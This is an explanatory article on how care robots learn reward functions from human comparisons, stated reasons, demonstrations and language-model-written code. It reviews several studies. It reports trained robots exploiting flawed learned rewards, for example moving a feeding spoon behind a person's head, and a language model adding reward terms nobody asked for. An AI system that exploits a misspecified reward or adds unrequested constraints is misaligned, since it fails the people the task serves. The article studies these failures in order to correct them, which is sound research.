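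The probability that the person chooses $A$ is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if $A$ is ahead by 1 point, and 95% if $A$ is ahead by 3 points. The software searches for the reward function that makes the person's actual choices most probable.

Take the robot that carries a cup, with a penalty of 1 per second and an unknown penalty of $w$ per newton. Suppose someone compares three pairs of runs, each with a faster run and a gentler one. (The answers are invented.)

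| Force saved by the gentler run | Extra time it takes | Person's choice | Weights that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 N | 6 s | Gentler | Above 0.67 |
| 5 N | 4 s | Gentler | Above 0.8 |
| 2 N | 4 s | Faster | Below 2 |

In the first pair, the gentler run's total is higher by $9w - 6$, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-(9w-6)})$ to choosing that run. The product of the three choices' probabilities measures how well each weight explains them together.

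| Force weight $w$ | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The best estimate is about 1.3, so this person would accept about 1.3 seconds of delay to avoid one newton. Three answers are too few to rule out 1 or even 2.

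Fixing the time penalty at 1 also fixes the model's assumption about how reliable the person is. If the software could change both weights, it would keep raising them, because larger weights make three consistent answers more probable under the model. Any ratio of the two weights between 0.8 and 2 would still agree with the answers.

With this method, the engineer doesn't have to guess how much of one term is worth how much of another, and differences in units no longer cause trouble because the software works with the actual seconds and newtons. But it can only adjust the weights of terms already in the reward function. Suppose the person actually dislikes a hand that approaches from above, and in all the gentler runs the hand happened to approach from below. Without a term for direction, the software would attribute the person's choices to force and make the force weight too large.

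### Accurate predictions and a spoon behind the head

Tien and colleagues tested what happens when software has to find the terms as well as the weights. Their reward function was a neural network. For feeding, its input at each step was 40 numbers, including the spoon's position, the force on the person and the amount of food in the mouth. They tested it as follows:

1. They trained an expert robot with the simulator's own reward function.
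2. They recorded 324 runs in which they replaced anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones.
3. They paired every run with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and marked the run with the higher simulator reward as the preferred one.
4. They fitted the neural network to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model.
5. They trained a new robot to maximize the network's reward and checked how well it did the task.

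The table shows the results for feeding, itch scratching and a simple two-jointed arm that reaches for a point.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |

These failures happened because the learned reward was wrong, not because the new robots were poorly trained. In feeding, the new robot maximized the learned reward very well, averaging 277 points, while the robot trained on the simulator's reward averaged only 124. Under the simulator's reward, the new robot averaged −27 and the other robot 129.

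The test comparisons didn't reveal the problem because they came from the same mixture of expert and random movement as the training data. If the test runs were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, 85% of the test pairs had runs with different levels, and most of those should be easy to judge. Training then pushed the robot towards behaviour that didn't appear in any of the comparisons.

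For feeding, the network had learned to use the *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. The table uses invented distances to show how signed and unsigned distance differ for a spoon on a front-to-back line through the mouth.

| Position of the spoon | Correct score (minus the distance) | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
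| 20 cm past it, behind the head | −20 | +20 |

The two scores are identical as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. In almost all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the comparisons did little to steer the network towards the correct score. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it. Learning the reward introduced this fault, which a hand-written reward that subtracts the distance to the mouth does not have.

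In another test, the network had no information about the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell to 4%. A robot trained with the simulator's reward also couldn't observe the food, but it succeeded 99% of the time because that reward still counted the food that reached the mouth. Leaving information about the food out of the learned reward therefore caused the drop in success.

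The control run in that test, where the network did have information about the food, reached 97%, so the 60% in the main experiment is not a fixed limit on learning from comparisons. The improvement probably came from using a larger network. Feeding was the only task in which larger networks steadily helped, and only with the full set of comparisons.

Itch scratching was harder to fix. To count as a scratch, the tool has to touch the right place, move far enough from its last point of contact and stay below a maximum force. The network had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but more data and larger networks didn't help. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added, by hand, an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened.

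They also tried to keep the robot close to the recorded behaviour by penalizing unfamiliar movements, but this made the results worse. In a preliminary test, they added comparisons of the robot's latest runs 50 times during training, and the robot still performed poorly. This is surprising because a few comparisons with a spoon behind the head ought to correct the signed distance. The trained robots also did much worse when a simulated person answered according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, even though only about 3% of the labels were wrong and test accuracy stayed high.

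All the choices came from the simulator's hand-set reward rather than from people, so the study tests whether software can recover a known reward function, not whether that function matches what people want. At ten seconds per pair, one person would need 145 hours to compare every pair of the 324 runs, although ranking the runs directly would take far fewer comparisons.

### Adding reasons and demonstrations

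Knowing which of two runs a person chose isn't enough to tell why they chose it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each choice. In their example, a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. A reward function based on colour fits all these choices but fails when the large box is blue.

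Their software turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space that the neural network uses to represent runs. It splits each run's representation into a part along that direction and a part unrelated to it, and trains the network to predict the choice from the first part. They then swapped the colours of the cubes and tested the network on camera images. Without reasons, a network trained on two tasks chose correctly 17% of the time in the picking task, because it relied mostly on colour. Adding reasons raised this to 71%, and training on four tasks with reasons raised it to 96%.

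The researchers generated all the choices and reasons automatically, and explanations from real people would be vaguer. A patient may know that a movement felt wrong without knowing whether the cause was speed, force or direction. Reasons also can't help if the data lacks the quantity they refer to. For example, "It pressed too hard" is of little use to a network whose only input is video.

Demonstrations and corrections carry more information than a choice. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) had 15 people teach a real robot arm that had not been given a list of reward terms. Each person guided the arm through the task twice, corrected its movement twice and ranked its runs twice. The software compared each demonstration or correction with slightly altered versions of the same movement and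 learned to score the person's version higher, so a few inputs produced many comparisons.

Five of the participants taught the arm to reach a goal while staying away from them. The arm's final movements were closer to the intended behaviour than those produced by three other learning methods. This is encouraging for comfort terms that depend on distance, but the researchers chose the tasks and scored the results with their own formulas. The tasks were also much simpler than feeding someone, and many people who need a care robot couldn't guide its arm by hand.

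### People choose the terms and comparisons set the weights

Tien and colleagues' scratching result suggests having people choose the reward terms and fitting the weights to comparisons. Shi and Knox set out a complete procedure for this in August 2026. The designer first describes the task in plain language, then lists the goals and keeps asking why each one matters until only fundamental goals are left. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then finds measurable quantities to stand in for each goal.

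The list will usually be too long and partly redundant, so the designer next draws a graph of which quantities cause which. A quantity counts as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its direct causes are covered. A standard algorithm then finds the smallest set of terms that covers everything the designer cares about, which should prevent double counting.

Suppose a designer wants to cover pain while a robot washes someone's arm, and believes pain depends on force and skin soreness. Asking about pain at every step would be burdensome, so the algorithm might choose force and soreness instead. If the designer forgets soreness, the graph shows force as the only cause, and the algorithm treats pain as fully covered. The procedure makes people look for missing terms systematically, but it can't detect a term that is missing from the graph.

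Even with the right graph, a weighted sum may be the wrong form for the reward function. A separate term for soreness would add the same amount to every run with the same patient, so it couldn't make force count for more on sore skin. The designer would need a term for force multiplied by soreness. Shi and Knox leave such combinations to the design of the terms.

The last step sets the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the software picks the next question to cut the rest roughly in half. In the cup example, the three answers left weights between 0.8 and 2. The next question could compare two runs, one of which uses 5 N less force but takes 7 seconds longer, because they are equally good at a weight of 1.4, the middle of that range. Five such questions would shrink the range from 1.2 to about 0.04.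 The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

This is efficient, but it relies on every answer being right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone whose true force weight is 1.9 has about an 8% chance of choosing the faster run in that question. If they did, the software would permanently discard every weight above 1.4. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that their questions never produce conflicting answers, but conflicting answers could also reveal a mistake. A Bradley-Terry fit would only make the higher weights less likely, so later answers could correct the mistake.

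Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how well people would answer such questions. A patient can compare two waiting times on paper but may have no idea how 7 N on the arm would feel compared with 12 N. The fitted reward is also still a weighted sum, so it could never select the balanced dressing policy from the earlier example, however accurately people answered.

### Asking about what the teaching left unclear

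People who teach a robot several things at once tend to neglect some of them. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu developed a way for the robot to detect neglected features from the demonstrations and ask for new demonstrations that cover them. Their *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons.

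The newer method sorts a given list of features into those the person taught well, those left unclear and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps the estimated weights of the well-taught features, discards those of the unclear ones and sets those of the irrelevant ones close to zero. The robot then asks the person to compare two runs, chosen to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. It can also name an unclear feature and ask the person to concentrate on it.

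In simulation, the movements the method chose after five questions scored 13% higher than those chosen by a standard method that relied equally on the demonstrations for every feature. Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated robot carrying coffee, with ten questions for each of two neglected features. Discarding the misleading estimates and naming the unclear feature each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001).

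The researchers told these people the four goals, showed them three good runs and scored the learned weights against a reward function the researchers had chosen. They also gave the software the correct list of unclear features. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known reward function efficiently this way, but it didn't test how well they can convey their own preferences.

Naming the unclear feature made the questions easier, but it can hide the trade-off that a weight represents. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the feature over the others. In simulations with one unclear feature, robots that kept directing attention to it improved at first and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how much it mattered relative to the others.

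Comparisons take little physical effort, which is an advantage for people with limited movement. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in an earlier group who guided the robot's arm by hand. But the runs were simulated, because arbitrary movements would be unsafe on a real robot. A safety filter would make real runs safe by showing only acceptable ones, but Merker and colleagues cite research showing that rewards learned from such runs overrate behaviour that people reject. Relying on simulation would be a bigger problem for touch, which a simulation can't convey.

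The list of features has to come from somewhere else. If it contains distance but not force, the robot will never ask about force.

### Reward code from everyday language

People often notice what is missing only when they watch the robot. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets them comment in their own words and uses language models to turn each comment into reward code. One model works out what the comment refers to and plans the reward in stages, and another writes the code. The software trains robots on several versions of the code, and the person watches videos of the results and picks the best one. They can then comment again, either to add to the goal or to replace it.

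The team tested 116 remarks in 35 sequences, all about simulated robot arms moving objects such as balls and cubes. The best policy for each remark succeeded 87% of the time on average. After 86% of the remarks, the person was more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one.

Both figures need careful interpretation. Success means meeting a condition that the language model usually wrote, so a robot can score well while ignoring the person's remark. Srivastava and colleagues found that the model sometimes barely changed the old code, so the robot kept succeeding at the old task. The 86% measures improvement over the last video, which is a lower standard than being happy with the robot. When people chose their favourite from several policies, about a third of the time it wasn't the one with the highest success rate.

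In one sequence, a person asked the robot to push a ball along the table instead of picking it up. The reward function had a penalty for opening the gripper, but the bonus for success outweighed it, so the most successful robots still picked up the ball. The person preferred a robot that pushed gently, even though it never got the ball to its target. A language model can therefore misjudge how heavily to weight a penalty against a bonus, just as an engineer can.

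The code for comfort has familiar faults too. When someone complained that a robot was "way too fast", the model wrote a penalty of 0.5 for every step in which the speed exceeded 0.02. The team's instructions call for this kind of fixed penalty, to avoid rewarding the robot for going ever slower. But like any event penalty, it doesn't grow as the robot goes further over the limit, and a faster movement incurs it for fewer steps. Over the same distance, the total penalty at a constant speed of 0.5 is a tenth of the total at 0.05. (This calculation is not in the paper.) If the robot can't finish its task below the limit, the total penalty is smallest when it goes as fast as possible.

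ROSETTA's results also provide little evidence about comfort. The team told people on one survey form not to comment on speed, and also asked them to tolerate some jitter. The team ruled out requests that depend on earlier events, such as pausing above an object before continuing, because the reward function has no record of earlier steps. A patient who wants the spoon to pause briefly before it enters the mouth would be making this kind of request.

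Language models may also add terms that nobody asked for. In one experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a model wrote a reward function that penalized a simulated figure for walking faster than 1 m/s or standing taller than 1.2 m, although neither was a mistake in that task.

ROSETTA makes it much easier to add a missing term than a fixed list of weights does, because a person only has to describe it. But the code can use only the quantities that the simulator provides. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of learned and generated rewards, warns that code can do exactly what its author specified and still miss the intended behaviour when important variables are unavailable.

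### Teaching a term that nobody listed

When a reward function is missing a term, better weights on the others may not help, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved. One remedy is to let people teach the missing term by example. In an earlier method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a person moves the robot's arm from a place where something is badly wrong to a place where it is fine, and a neural network learns a new term that decreases along the path.

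When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a cup and change posture, so the correction can have several explanations. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) adds the option of moving the laptop in a virtual scene while keeping the robot's movement fixed. Since nothing else changes, the laptop must be the reason for the edit.

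In their test, a laptop stood next to a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid. When trained on arm movements, none of the four networks learned that only the laptop mattered. When they were trained on edits to the scene instead, one learned a term close to the correct one, two learned to avoid too large an area, and the fourth failed. The researchers made all the movements and edits themselves, so it isn't yet known how well other people could teach this way.

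The new term can only use information that the network receives as input. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The older method's network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same term for open and closed cups. Teaching a robot to be gentle with a sore elbow could fail in the same way. If the network's inputs include position but not force, moving the robot's arm away from the elbow can teach it to avoid the elbow, but not to touch it lightly.
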